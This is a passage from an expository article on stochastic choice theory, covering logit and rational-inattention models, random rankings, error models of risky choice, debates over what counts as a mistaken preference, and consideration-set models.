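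What we can conclude about her preference depends on what the cost represents. If it is the effort of choosing carefully, then u is her preference, and the 30 per cent of choices that go to B are errors not worth the effort of preventing. But she may instead like to randomize, as some subjects in laboratory experiments appear to do. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen when someone is unsure of her own true utility and hedges against the worst case. Her preference is then over ways of dividing her choices between the options, and she likes the 70–30 mixture best, so picking B is not an error.

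Other cost functions lead to other formulas, some of which describe behavior that no random utility model can produce. There are also random utility models that no cost function matches. Both kinds of model can produce the logit formula, so choices that fit it are not evidence for one kind over the other.

### Paying for information

Matějka and McKay derive the formula by assuming that the chooser does not know what each option is worth but can learn more at a cost. A firm choosing between job candidates, for example, can decide how long to interview them and what to ask. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is high when many possibilities are about equally likely. Information costs λ for each unit by which the firm expects to reduce its uncertainty. The firm gathers the most useful information until more would not be worth the cost, then hires whoever looks best. This approach is called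 rational inattention.

Because the firm stops short of certainty, it sometimes hires the wrong person. If u(x) is what candidate x is actually worth to it, the probability of hiring x is

e^((u(x) + α(x))/λ) / (sum of e^((u(y) + α(y))/λ) over all candidates y).

The weight α(x) reflects how promising the candidate seemed before the interviews. It depends on the firm's prior beliefs and on the cost of information, but not on the candidate's actual worth. When information becomes more expensive, the firm's choice depends more on its prior beliefs and less on the candidates' actual worth.

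The plain logit formula holds only if swapping the options' names would not change the chooser's prior beliefs. All the weights are then equal and cancel. Otherwise the scores reflect both the options' value and the chooser's prior expectations. If A has the more impressive CV, the firm might hire A 70 per cent of the time even when A and B would be equally good. An analyst who fitted the plain formula would find a score difference of 0.847 and mistake it for a difference in value.

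Utility here is an option's actual payoff, which the chooser wants but has not fully discovered. Choosing the worse option is a mistake in hindsight, even though she made the best use of her attention. The model also handles the bus example better. If the commuter knows that the two buses will take the same time, even if she doesn't know how long, she treats them as one option and the train keeps its share.

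A new option can also make her more likely to choose an existing one, which cannot happen in any random utility model. To observe such differences, though, an analyst may have to vary people's prior beliefs. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) allow information costs other than the entropy cost and show that, for one given set of prior beliefs, rational inattention can then reproduce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with a fixed part and an added random term.

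The logit formula can be used without assuming that anyone is making a choice. Fang and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model has the highest total entropy of any set of pair probabilities with given average scores. A statistician could therefore use it to summarize how often each sports team wins while assuming as little else as possible. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that analysts can use or misuse the logit model without reference to any theory of choice. A score fitted this way only summarizes the data, and calling it a utility requires a further claim about the people who produced the data.

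### The scale parameter

Even if we knew which process was at work, we could not recover the size of a utility difference from the choices alone. Let λ multiply the random terms in the Gumbel model, so that the total utility of an option is u(x) plus λ times a Gumbel draw. For two options,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((u(A) − u(B))/λ)).

This λ, the scale parameter, measures how noisy choices are in the Gumbel model. It takes the same place in the formula as the cost of precision for Fudenberg and colleagues and the price of information for Matějka and McKay. Some authors use its reciprocal instead. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, for example, multiplies utility by a parameter μ, so a large μ means little noise.

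A 70–30 split between A and B implies that (u(A) − u(B))/λ is 0.847. The utility difference could be 0.847 with λ equal to 1, or 8.47 with λ equal to 10. Yellott proved that random utility models that differ only by such a rescaling give the same probabilities on menus of every size, so more data of the same kind will not determine λ. Analysts usually set λ to 1 and so measure utility in units of noise.

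A small score difference is therefore ambiguous. If someone picks A 52 per cent of the time, the difference is only 0.08. She may hardly care which option she gets, or she may care a great deal and be choosing in a hurry, with poor information about both.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. If one person picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and another picks it 90 per cent of the time, the score differences are 0.847 and 2.197. The second person's utility difference may be 2.6 times as large, or the two may have the same utilities, with 2.6 times as much noise in the first person's choices. When one person judges two pairs of options, the ratio of the score differences equals the ratio of the utility differences, but only if λ is the same for both pairs. This condition is the counterpart of Thurstone's assumption of equal dispersions, and it fails if one pair is harder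 to compare than the other.

We can remove λ by measuring utility differences in a unit from outside the model, such as dollars. Suppose A and B are products, and each extra dollar on the price of A lowers its score by 0.2. A's lead of 0.847 is then worth 0.847/0.2, or about $4.24. Both numbers have been divided by λ, so it cancels. To compare this amount with another person's, we would still have to know how much a dollar matters to each of them.

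## Variation as changing taste: a probability distribution over rankings

Thurstone's Case V and the Gumbel model both give each option a fixed utility and add a random term, so the fixed part can be read as the person's real preference and the random term as noise. The general random utility model has no fixed part. In its simplest form, the person has a complete ranking of the options on each occasion, drawn at random from a probability distribution, and chooses the available option ranked highest. The distribution is the only thing about the person that stays the same across occasions. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak, Davidson's coauthor, studied this model in a 1960 paper.

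### From rankings to choice probabilities

Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues (2025), in *Random Preference Model*, give an example with three options, x, y and z. The six possible rankings, written from best to worst, have these probabilities:

| xyz | xzy | yxz | yzx | zxy | zyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

When only x and y are available, the person takes x under every ranking that puts x above y, namely xyz, xzy and zxy. Their probabilities add up to 0.65. When z is available too, she takes x only under the rankings that begin with x, so its probability falls to 0.40. In general,

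p(x, M) = total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in menu M.

Any model with random utilities reduces to a probability distribution over rankings as long as ties never occur, because each draw of utilities ranks the options and the ranking alone determines the choice. The logit formula corresponds to particular distributions over rankings, but most others violate Luce's axiom. In the example, the odds of x to y are about 1.9 to 1 without z and 1.6 to 1 with it.

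This freedom solves the problem of the two buses. The commuter can rank the train above both buses half the time and below both the other half, with the red bus ahead of the blue one as often as behind it. She then takes the train half the time whether the company runs one bus or two.

The freedom also makes the model less informative, because choices from pairs no longer determine choices from every larger menu, as they do under Luce's axiom. Someone with the same pairwise probabilities as in the example might choose x from the full menu between 30 and 55 per cent of the time, depending on the probabilities of her rankings.

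### What changing taste cannot explain

Block and Marschak's model lets taste change at any moment, but it requires each ranking to have the same probability whatever is on the menu, so changing tastes cannot explain every pattern of choices. The model therefore avoids a problem George Katona complained of in 1953, that when people contradicted utility theory, one could always blame their changing tastes and keep the theory (recounted in Lenfant 2018, *Probabilising the consumer*).

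One consequence is that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the choice probability of an option already on it. This property is called regularity. It holds because any ranking that puts x above both y and z also puts x above y, so every ranking that leads a person to choose x from {x, y, z} also leads her to choose x from {x, y}.

Decoys challenge regularity. A decoy is an option meant to make x more attractive. It is worse than x in every respect, but not worse than x's rival y in every respect. Ghaderi and colleagues argue that decoys violate regularity only in extreme cases, which are rare in practice. Their model allows a decoy to raise the odds of x to y if it takes its share disproportionately from y. But if nobody chooses the decoy, the shares of x and y must stay the same, because neither can rise and they must still add up to 1. If some people do choose the decoy, the model has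 to give them rankings that put it above x, even though x is better in every respect.

Regularity is a complete test of the model when there are three options, as Block and Marschak showed, but not when there are four. Suppose someone chooses a 50 per cent of the time from {a, b}, 40 per cent from {a, b, c}, 40 per cent from {a, b, d} and 25 per cent from all four. Adding options never raises a's share, so regularity holds, but no distribution over rankings gives these numbers. Under the model, she ranks a above b on 50 occasions in 100. On 40 of those 50 she also ranks a above c, and on 40 of them she also ranks a above d, so on at least 30 she ranks a above both. She should therefore choose a from the full menu at least 30 per cent of the time, not 25.

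In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that a complete test consists of checks like this one. For each option x and each menu M that contains it (including the menu with only x on it, where its probability is 1), compute

K(x, M) = sum of (−1)^k · p(x, N) over all menus N that contain M,

where k is the number of options that N has and M lacks. The data fit some distribution over rankings if and only if K(x, M) is never negative. For the numbers above,

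K(a, {a, b}) = 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.25 = −0.05.

If the model were true, this would be the probability that she ranks a above b but below both c and d. We start with the occasions when a beats b, subtract those when it also beats c and those when it also beats d, and add back the ones we subtracted twice. A probability cannot be negative, so the model does not describe her choices.

Falmagne's test needs a choice probability for every menu. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, but ten options form 1,013. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) restates the condition so that it applies to whatever menus the analyst has. Each ranking is represented by a string of zeros and ones, with a single 1 per menu marking the option that ranking would choose. The data fit the model if and only if they are a weighted average of these strings.

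For choices between pairs, the model implies a triangle inequality. The probability of choosing x over z is at most the probability of choosing x over y plus the probability of choosing y over z, because anyone who ranks x above z must rank x above y or y above z. According to Ghaderi and colleagues, when there are fewer than six options, any pairwise probabilities that satisfy this inequality fit the model. The inequality is much weaker than the Bradley–Terry model's requirement. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 84.5 per cent of the time, but a distribution over rankings allows anything from 40 to 100 per cent.

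### A cycle made of transitive rankings

At the bottom of that range, the person usually chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. In the simplest case, she has three equally likely rankings, abc, bca and cab. She ranks a above b in abc and cab, b above c in abc and bca, and c above a in bca and cab, so she makes each of these choices two times in three. In Davidson and Marschak's terms, her stochastic preferences form a cycle, even though she always chooses by a transitive ranking.

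People who study voting call this a Condorcet cycle. If three voters hold the three rankings, a majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and another prefers c to a. *Intrinsic Variability in Group and Individual Decision Making* uses this correspondence to draw conclusions about majority voting from a model of one person's varying preferences.

The model limits how strong a cycle can be. No single ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, so each includes at most two of these comparisons. The probabilities of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a can therefore add up to at most 2. If each were 70 per cent, they would add up to 2.1, which would refute the model.

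A single person can also give cyclical answers, as Braga notes in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* If she answers each of the three questions using a ranking drawn independently at random, her answers will be cyclical one time in three. If equal groups in a population each hold one of the three rankings permanently, no one will give cyclical answers, though the pooled shares will be the same.

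### Two distributions behind the same choices

An analyst who knows the exact choice probability of every option on every menu can calculate the probability of each ranking if there are three options, but may not be able to if there are four. An example from Peter Fishburn (1998) shows this. In one population, half the people have the ranking abcd and half have badc. In another, half have abdc and half have bacd. Everyone in both populations ranks a and b above c and d. When a and b are both available, each gets half the choices. When only one of them is available, everyone chooses it. When only c and d are available, each gets half. The two populations therefore have the same choice probabilities on every menu, even though they have no ranking in common.

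The difference could matter if, for example, a is a large left-wing party, b a large right-wing party, c a small left-wing party and d a small right-wing party. In the population with abcd and badc, supporters of the large left-wing party prefer the small left-wing party to the small right-wing one. In the population with abdc and bacd, they prefer the small right-wing party. The first electorate divides into left and right and the second does not, but they would produce identical results in every election by secret ballot.

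If the voters have fixed rankings, the analyst can tell which population he has by recording each voter's choices between a and b and then between c and d. This may not work for one person with changing taste, because her ranking can change between the two questions. The analyst would have to ask for her whole ranking at once and hope that she reported it correctly.

Choice probabilities still determine some features of the distribution. Falmagne proved that any two distributions that give the same choice probabilities on every menu also agree on how often each option holds each position in the ranking. In both of Fishburn's populations, a comes first half the time and second half the time. Choice probabilities do not in general determine how often particular positions of different options occur together in the same ranking.

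Ghaderi and colleagues see an advantage in using distributions over rankings to find the most common preference. They acknowledge that recovering a full distribution requires restricting which rankings are possible. In Fishburn's example, finding even the most common rankings requires such a restriction, since half the people in one population hold the ranking abcd and nobody in the other does.

We can infer even less from the data about the sizes of utilities. Suppose a person chooses A over B 70 times in 100. A's utility might be 1 higher on those 70 occasions and B's 10 higher on the other 30, which gives B the higher average utility by 2.3. If we swap the two sizes, A has the higher average by 6.7. Her choices are the same in both cases, so without further assumptions we can't even tell from them which option has the higher average utility. Thurstone's model and the Gumbel model yield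 distances between options only because they assume a particular shape for the distribution of the random term.

### One person's states or the analyst's ignorance

The mathematics does not specify whose rankings these are. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) distinguishes two cases. The rankings may belong to one person on different occasions or to different people who look alike in the data, and the probabilities mean different things in each case.

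In 1963, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Marschak applied the model to one person's choices among gambles. According to Braga, theirs was the first version in which every ranking obeys expected utility theory. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, developed the approach as an alternative to two models of error and extended it to other theories of choice under risk. They use the term "core theory" for the theory that every ranking must obey. Braga says that people in this model have variable or imprecise preferences but do not make errors. Bhatia and Loomes's chooser would be an example if her α varied but she made no mistakes.

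When all of this person's rankings put one option above another, she always chooses the higher one. If every ranking puts more money above less, for example, she always takes six cents over five. Such certain choices were a problem for Davidson and Marschak's definition of utility differences, but here they show only that her rankings agree on that choice.

Braga tested how well this kind of variation can explain a well-known puzzle called preference reversal. Experimenters ask subjects to choose between a safe gamble, such as a 97 per cent chance of £8, and a risky one, such as a 31 per cent chance of £32, and to price each. Many choose the safe gamble but price the risky one higher, while far fewer do the opposite. If a new ranking governs each decision, a person may choose one gamble and price the other higher without making a mistake. Braga found distributions over rankings that reproduce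 the lopsided pattern, but they are hard to justify. They also cannot explain the more even pattern that some experiments found after repetition and feedback, which requires different distributions. So the model can fit preference reversal, but that fit is weak evidence that changing taste is the cause.

A momentary state may also be something other than a taste. Karni and Safra (2015), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, assume that randomly selected "states of mind" govern a person's choices, and they study how she perceives the process that selects them. In 1936, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave an early probabilistic account of the consumer. Lenfant explains that the probabilities in this account represented hesitation between options that the consumer could not immediately tell apart. The ordinary theory was a limiting case that applied only if she had plenty of time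 to choose. If a consumer's choices settle down when she has time to think, she seems to have had trouble discovering her preference, rather than to have had several.

Economists who study demand usually have data on many people and often interpret the randomness as a result of their own ignorance. Charles Manski set out this interpretation in 1977. Each person knows her own utilities and chooses the best option, but the analyst does not observe everything that determines those utilities, so he describes them with a probability distribution. He treats her as if he had drawn her at random from a population of people who look alike to him.

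McFadden (2000), in *Economic Choices*, contrasts this approach with earlier practice. Before the 1960s, economists treated the market as if it were one representative consumer and attributed departures from her predicted behavior to errors in the data, rather than to unobserved factors "within or across individual agents". "Within" covers factors that may change from day to day for the same person. A diner who always orders soup in cold weather and salad in warm weather looks random to an analyst who has no record of the weather.

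A model can also contain both kinds of variation. McFadden and Train (2000) analyse a version of the logit model in which the weights that people put on an option's attributes, such as price, are random. On one interpretation, the weights vary because tastes differ across a population, and each person still chooses according to the logit formula. The random weights then describe disagreement between people, but the remaining randomness in each person's choices could be error or changing taste.

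Ghaderi and colleagues remark that one can use the same mathematics under all these interpretations, and that uncertainty in the analyst's inferences is often impossible to distinguish in the data from randomness in behavior. This may be good enough for predicting market shares, but not for learning what anybody prefers.

### Which of these is the preference

If the rankings are momentary states of one person, her preference is most naturally understood as the ranking she has when she chooses. That ranking is complete and transitive, and it explains the choice. On this view, "she prefers A to B", like "she is hungry", can be true at noon and false at three. If she chooses A 70 times in 100, the figure measures how often she has that preference, not how strong it is.

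We could instead call the whole distribution her preference, since a preference arguably should last longer than a moment. But a distribution over rankings is not itself a ranking, and majority, the obvious rule for combining the rankings into one, gives a cycle for abc, bca and cab. In Fishburn's example, one person alternates between abcd and badc, and another between abdc and bacd. Their choice probabilities are the same on every menu, yet on this view their preferences differ. That is acceptable if preferences are psychological states that choices reveal only in part, but not if a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice.

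Such a person could say that the preference is a disposition to choose with certain frequencies, as a fair die is disposed to land on six one time in six. Fishburn's two choosers then have the same preference. But the rankings were meant to explain these frequencies, and the disposition only restates them, as does Davidson and Marschak's "stochastically prefers". The disposition can also be cyclical even when every ranking behind it is transitive. Fudenberg and colleagues' chooser who likes to randomize is a different case, because she ranks the 70–30 mixture itself above getting A every time.

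If people's tastes are fixed and the randomness comes only from the analyst's ignorance of them, each person's preference is her own fixed ranking. The probability distribution over rankings is nobody's preference. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer A. Nobody's preference is a disposition to choose A 70 per cent of the time, since each person may repeat her own choice every time. The probability that the analyst assigns to a particular person also depends on what he knows about her. If he learns that 60 of the 100 are under forty and that 54 of those 60 prefer A, he should raise the probability that a thirty-year-old in the group prefers A from 70 to 90 per cent, although her preference has not changed.

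## Variation as error around a fixed ranking

The error reading replaces Block and Marschak's many rankings with a single fixed one. Turning this reading into a model requires specifying when a person fails to choose by her ranking. Two proposals from 1994 became standard in research on gambles, one by David Harless and Colin Camerer and the other by John Hey and Chris Orme.

### Lapses and misjudgments

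Harless and Camerer assumed, as Braga explains, that the chance of choosing the lower-ranked option is the same for every person and every choice. If that chance is e, then

P(A over B) = 1 − e if A ranks higher, and e if B ranks higher.

A constant error rate makes sense if errors come from lapses, which economists call trembles. Someone who has misunderstood the task or stopped concentrating may choose as if by tossing a coin. If she trembles with probability t, she still picks the better option in half of those cases, so the error rate e is t/2 and cannot exceed one half. If she chooses the better option, A, in 70 of 100 comparisons, e is 0.3 and t is 0.6.

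In Hey and Orme's model, the person does compare the options but misjudges the difference between them. She chooses A if u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0, where ε is a normally distributed error with a mean of zero. More generally,

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B))/λ),

where F is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero and λ is the scale parameter. Economists often call this a Fechner error, after Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics. The equation is Thurstone's Case V if F is the normal curve and the Bradley–Terry model if F is the logistic. It becomes a model of error only when someone claims that u is the person's preference and that the rest is miscalculation.

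The two models make different predictions about both easy and hard choices. If e is 0.3, the tremble model predicts that people will choose no money over a large sum 30 per cent of the time. In the Fechner model, a utility gap ten times the one that produces a 70–30 split is more than five standard deviations of the error, so people almost never choose the worse option. As two options approach equal value, the Fechner model predicts a nearly even split, while the tremble model predicts 70–30 until the options are exactly tied. Mosteller and Nogee's acceptance rates changed gradually, which fits a Fechner error, since trembles alone would have produced a jump from e to 1 − e at the threshold.

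The constant error rate has done badly in tests. Harless and Camerer could reject it using their own method, whatever theory of choice they combined it with. Trembles are still used as a supplement, because adding them to Hey and Orme's model improved its fit in a later analysis that Braga describes.

If an analyst fits either model to pooled data, disagreement between people will look like error. Apesteguia and Ballester (2020), in *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, used the pooled choices of 87 people between pairs of lotteries to calculate the largest share of the data each model could account for. A single ranking without error accounted for 51 per cent. Adding trembles raised this to 68 per cent, but only if lapses occurred in 51 per cent of choices. It is hard to believe that the subjects chose at random half the time, and the pooled figures do not rule out that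 many of them ranked the lotteries differently.

### Reading the ranking off the choices

In both models, we can find a person's preference by seeing which option she chooses more than half the time. This works because F is above one half exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B), and trembles move every choice probability towards one half but never past it. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, traces the practice to the 1950s.

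The recipe yields a ranking only if majority choices do not form a cycle. This condition, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she chooses A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the probability that she chooses A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. If she chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, for example, she must choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Trembles and Fechner errors both satisfy the strong condition, but a distribution over rankings can violate even the weak one, as the cycle made of abc, bca and cab showed.

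People often violate strong stochastic transitivity, and an example in McCausland's *Random Consumer Demand* shows why. Suppose a shopper is equally likely to choose two pears and an apple or two apples and a pear. She would always choose the second bundle over the same bundle with a sliver cut off one apple. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires that cutting off the sliver raise her probability of choosing the first bundle from one half to one, even though the second bundle has barely changed.

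Moderate stochastic transitivity replaces "the larger" with "the smaller" and avoids this result because it requires only that she choose the pears at least half the time. According to Wilcox, it describes behavior better in many studies. A Fechner model can satisfy it if λ varies from pair to pair in the right way, with less noise when the options are similar. The option chosen more often is still the higher-ranked one, because changing λ never changes the sign of the utility difference.

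The recipe also requires that errors favor neither option. Braga works through a case in which they do favor one, using the £8 and £32 gambles from the preference reversal experiments. Suppose a subject who has to price them sometimes gives up and names a random amount between zero and the prize. When she does this for both, she will price the £32 gamble higher 87.5 per cent of the time, even if she prefers the £8 one. If she did it every time, the majority of her answers would reflect only the sizes of the prizes.

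Her ranking must also stay fixed while the analyst collects the data. In several experiments, subjects drifted towards safer choices as they repeated the task. Wilcox thinks their choices probably became less noisy, which would fit the error reading, but a gradual change of taste could produce the same pattern. If her taste varies and she also makes mistakes, the analyst can infer the wrong preference from the majority choice, as Bhatia and Loomes's example of the sure five dollars showed.

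Finally, the analyst needs enough choices to tell a preference from chance. Someone who decides by tossing a coin will pick A at least 7 times in about one out of every six series of 10 choices. The problem is worse when the analyst predicts choices in a new setting. Wilcox simulated subjects whose preferences never changed, estimated each one's preferences from 100 choices, and used the estimates to predict 50 choices among gambles with different prizes. The estimates typically explained barely 10 per cent of the differences between subjects, while the true choice probabilities would have explained 60 or 70 per cent. Poor prediction from one setting to another is therefore weak evidence that people lack a stable preference.

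### Choosing what is plainly worse

In a Fechner model, the chance of an error depends only on the utility gap, so the model predicts badly when the gap is small but the choice is obvious. Suppose someone's utility equals the expected number of dollars, and she chooses a sure $6 over an even chance of $10 or nothing 70 per cent of the time. With a logistic F, a gap of one dollar then produces a score difference of 0.847. For a choice between $6.00 and $5.90, the score difference is 0.085, and the model predicts that she will take the smaller sum 48 per cent of the time, which nobody does. Bhatia and Loomes note that models with only this noise predict far more choices of transparently worse gambles than experimenters observe.

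Wilcox's remedy is to assume that the person first checks whether one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. The check is quick, and if one option passes, she doesn't need to compare utilities and can err only through a tremble. An analyst who already allows for trembles can add this stage without another parameter.

The remedy works only where people can see that one option is worse. When the description of the gambles hides this, people choose the worse one too often for trembles to explain, although Wilcox adds that the evidence comes from experiments with little or no real money at stake. A pattern like this makes sense if the errors arise while a person is comparing the options, but it would be odd if each option came with its own random term.

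### More averse to risk, but more likely to gamble

A subtler problem concerns comparisons between people. Economists often assume that the utility of m dollars is

u(m) = m^(1−r)/(1 − r),

or ln m when r is 1. The number r measures aversion to risk, and the higher it is, the less a large prize adds to the utility of a small one. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, against a sure $5. People with an r below about 0.19 rank the gamble higher, and people with a higher r prefer the $5. One would expect the probability of gambling to keep falling as r rises.

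With logit errors and λ set to 1, the probability of taking the gamble falls to 22 per cent at an r of 0.75 and then starts to rise. Someone with an r of 5, who is extremely averse to risk, would take the gamble 44 per cent of the time. This happens because the formula shrinks the utilities of all these sums towards zero as r grows, while the noise stays the same size. Multiplying all her utilities by a constant leaves her ranking of gambles unchanged, so the shrinking is no part of her preference, but in a Fechner model it makes her look nearly indifferent.

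Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the problem arises for both this family of utility functions and the other common one, whatever the distribution of the independent random terms. It affects every pair of gambles in which people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. The same choice probability may then fit two very different values of r. In the example, someone who gambles 33 per cent of the time could have an r of about 0.32 or of 2.

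Apesteguia and Ballester estimated risk aversion, r, from the choices of 253 experimental subjects. The standard model gave 0.66, and a model in which r itself varies at random gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the model with a random r, in which higher risk aversion always makes gambling less likely. They describe the variation in r as an error that distorts the person's r, but mathematically the model is a distribution over rankings. Even if someone adopts it to repair the view that variation is error, it fits changing tastes equally well.

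Wilcox proposed a different repair, called contextual utility, which keeps the error in the comparison. It divides the utility difference by the range of utilities at stake:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / (λ · (u(best) − u(worst)))),

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest prizes that either gamble can pay. This amounts to giving $1 a utility of 0 and $60 a utility of 1 for everyone. The gamble is then worth 0.1 to each person, while the utility of $5 rises with r, from 0.07 when r is zero to almost 1 when r is 5. With λ at 0.2 for contextual utility, the probabilities of choosing the gamble are:

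| Risk aversion (r) | Standard logit error | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 29% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

Contextual utility implies that people discriminate less finely when the prizes are spread more widely, which might be false. Apesteguia and Ballester also object that contextual utility does not solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible prizes.

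The form of the error can affect what researchers infer about taste from an experiment. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people made more safe choices when all the prizes were larger, and inferred that risk aversion increases with the stakes. Wilcox points out that their error model depends on the ratio of the two utilities. If r is constant, multiplying every prize by ten leaves that ratio unchanged, so only a change in risk aversion could explain the result. In a Fechner model, larger prizes widen the utility gap when r is below 1, so a person with a constant r who prefers the safe option will choose it more reliably.

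### What counts as an error

All these models assume that a choice can be wrong, so they need a standard other than the choice itself. Sometimes there is an obvious one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy suppliers that sell an identical product under different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Nobody doubts that they would rather pay less, and anyone can calculate which tariff costs less for a given amount of energy. There is no similar calculation for whether someone should prefer an apple to a Mars bar.

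The error models count a choice as an error when it differs from the one the person makes most often. If that is all "error" means, then "she errs 30 per cent of the time" only repeats that she chose B 30 times. The majority also depends on when one asks. In a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A researcher who asked mostly in the late afternoon might conclude that a worker prefers Mars bars to apples and sometimes picks an apple by mistake. Asking mostly after lunch could reverse the conclusion.

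More data will not help if the majority choice is stable within each setting but differs between settings. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and they asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the owners and $3.12 among the choosers. At a price of $5, most owners would keep the mug and most choosers would take the money. It is hard to see why being handed the mug first should more than double its value, but that doesn't show which valuation is mistaken.

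Another standard is what the person would choose after reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage applied it to himself. He first preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He then preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate expected utility theory, which Savage defended as a standard of rational choice.

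He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every prize. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, $500,000 in the first case and nothing in the second. Both decisions therefore depend only on tickets 1 to 11, and in both he must choose between $500,000 on all eleven and $2,500,000 on ten of them. Seeing that the two problems were the same when described this way reassured him that the theory was right and his pair of answers was wrong.

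Reflection is a better standard than the majority of a person's choices, because she can disown a choice that she would make every time. But as Infante and colleagues observe, the theory does not determine which of Savage's answers was the mistake, since he could have become consistent by changing either one. Someone else might look at the tickets and reject the theory instead. And if a person's answers on reflection vary from day to day, they do not provide the fixed ranking that the models require.

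A more demanding standard is what she would choose with full information. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard works well for misread labels and misunderstood words, but it assumes that such a person would have a definite ranking of the options.

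### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues challenge that assumption. They imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit by picking whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available piece of information. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine which is better for him, all things considered. If they do not, and he still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent item, he violates no principle of reasoning by following it. A perfect reasoner's choices would then also depend on the display.

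If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to settle on a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. Infante and colleagues argue that a ranking he made up to meet this requirement was hardly in Joe's mind all along. They conclude that economists who treat context-dependent choices as mistakes are picturing an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody explains how this agent arrives at its complete and consistent preferences.

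Their argument concerns choices that shift systematically with context, rather than randomly, and we can accept that a customer misread a tariff without believing in an inner agent. But the argument casts doubt on the fixed ranking that the error models assume. Someone who hasn't settled whether cake or fruit is better may still choose cake 70 times in 100 because of where it is placed. A Fechner model would assign her a utility difference and count the other 30 choices as errors, even though she had no ranking to depart from.

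The philosopher Daniel Hausman offered the most developed defence of correcting preferences for mistakes. He defines a preference as a person's ranking of two options after she has considered everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them. A preference defined this way resembles a judgment, so it can rest on a false belief or bad reasoning. Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *On the Econ within*, their reply to his comments, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

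*The Econ within or the Econ above* answers more directly by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If correcting a preference means making her attitudes coherent, nobody has to make the implausible assumption that a flawless reasoner is hidden inside her. However, conflicting attitudes can usually be made coherent in several ways, as Savage's answers could, so calling one of the choices an error requires a reason to prefer one of those ways.

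B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have a more modest aim. They would discard the choices a person made when something impaired her attention or her ability to process information, and rank two options only if the remaining choices agree. For the 70–30 record, they would need to find out when she misread a label or lost track of the odds. If all the remaining choices favor A, there is good reason to call the discarded choices of B errors. If the remaining choices still split, the method leaves A and B unranked, even if she chose A more often.

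## Variation from attention: consideration-set models

A person with one fixed ranking may choose differently from day to day because she does not notice every option on the menu. Economists and marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options she notices and chooses from. In a consideration-set model, she always takes the highest-ranked option in that set. Her choices vary only because the set changes, not because her taste changes or she misjudges a comparison.

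Manzini and Mariotti (2014) proposed an influential model of this kind in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. An earlier version (2012) gave the examples of a shopper who buys a computer without knowing all the latest models, a hurried doctor who overlooks the relevant disease, and an ideological voter who refuses to consider some candidates whatever their policies.

### Preferred, but chosen half as often

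Let γ(x) be the probability that the person notices option x. Manzini and Mariotti assume that this probability is the same on every menu, and that noticing one option makes her neither more nor less likely to notice another. She chooses x when she notices it and misses everything she ranks higher:

p(x, M) = γ(x) · (product of 1 − γ(y) over all options y in M that rank above x).

Suppose a shopper ranks laptop A above laptop B. She notices A with probability 0.3, perhaps because it is on a low shelf, and B with probability 0.9, independently of A. She buys A whenever she notices it, which is 30 per cent of the time. She buys B when she notices B and misses A, which is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent of the time. The other 7 per cent of the time, she notices neither and buys nothing. She therefore buys A less than half as often as B, even though she prefers A.

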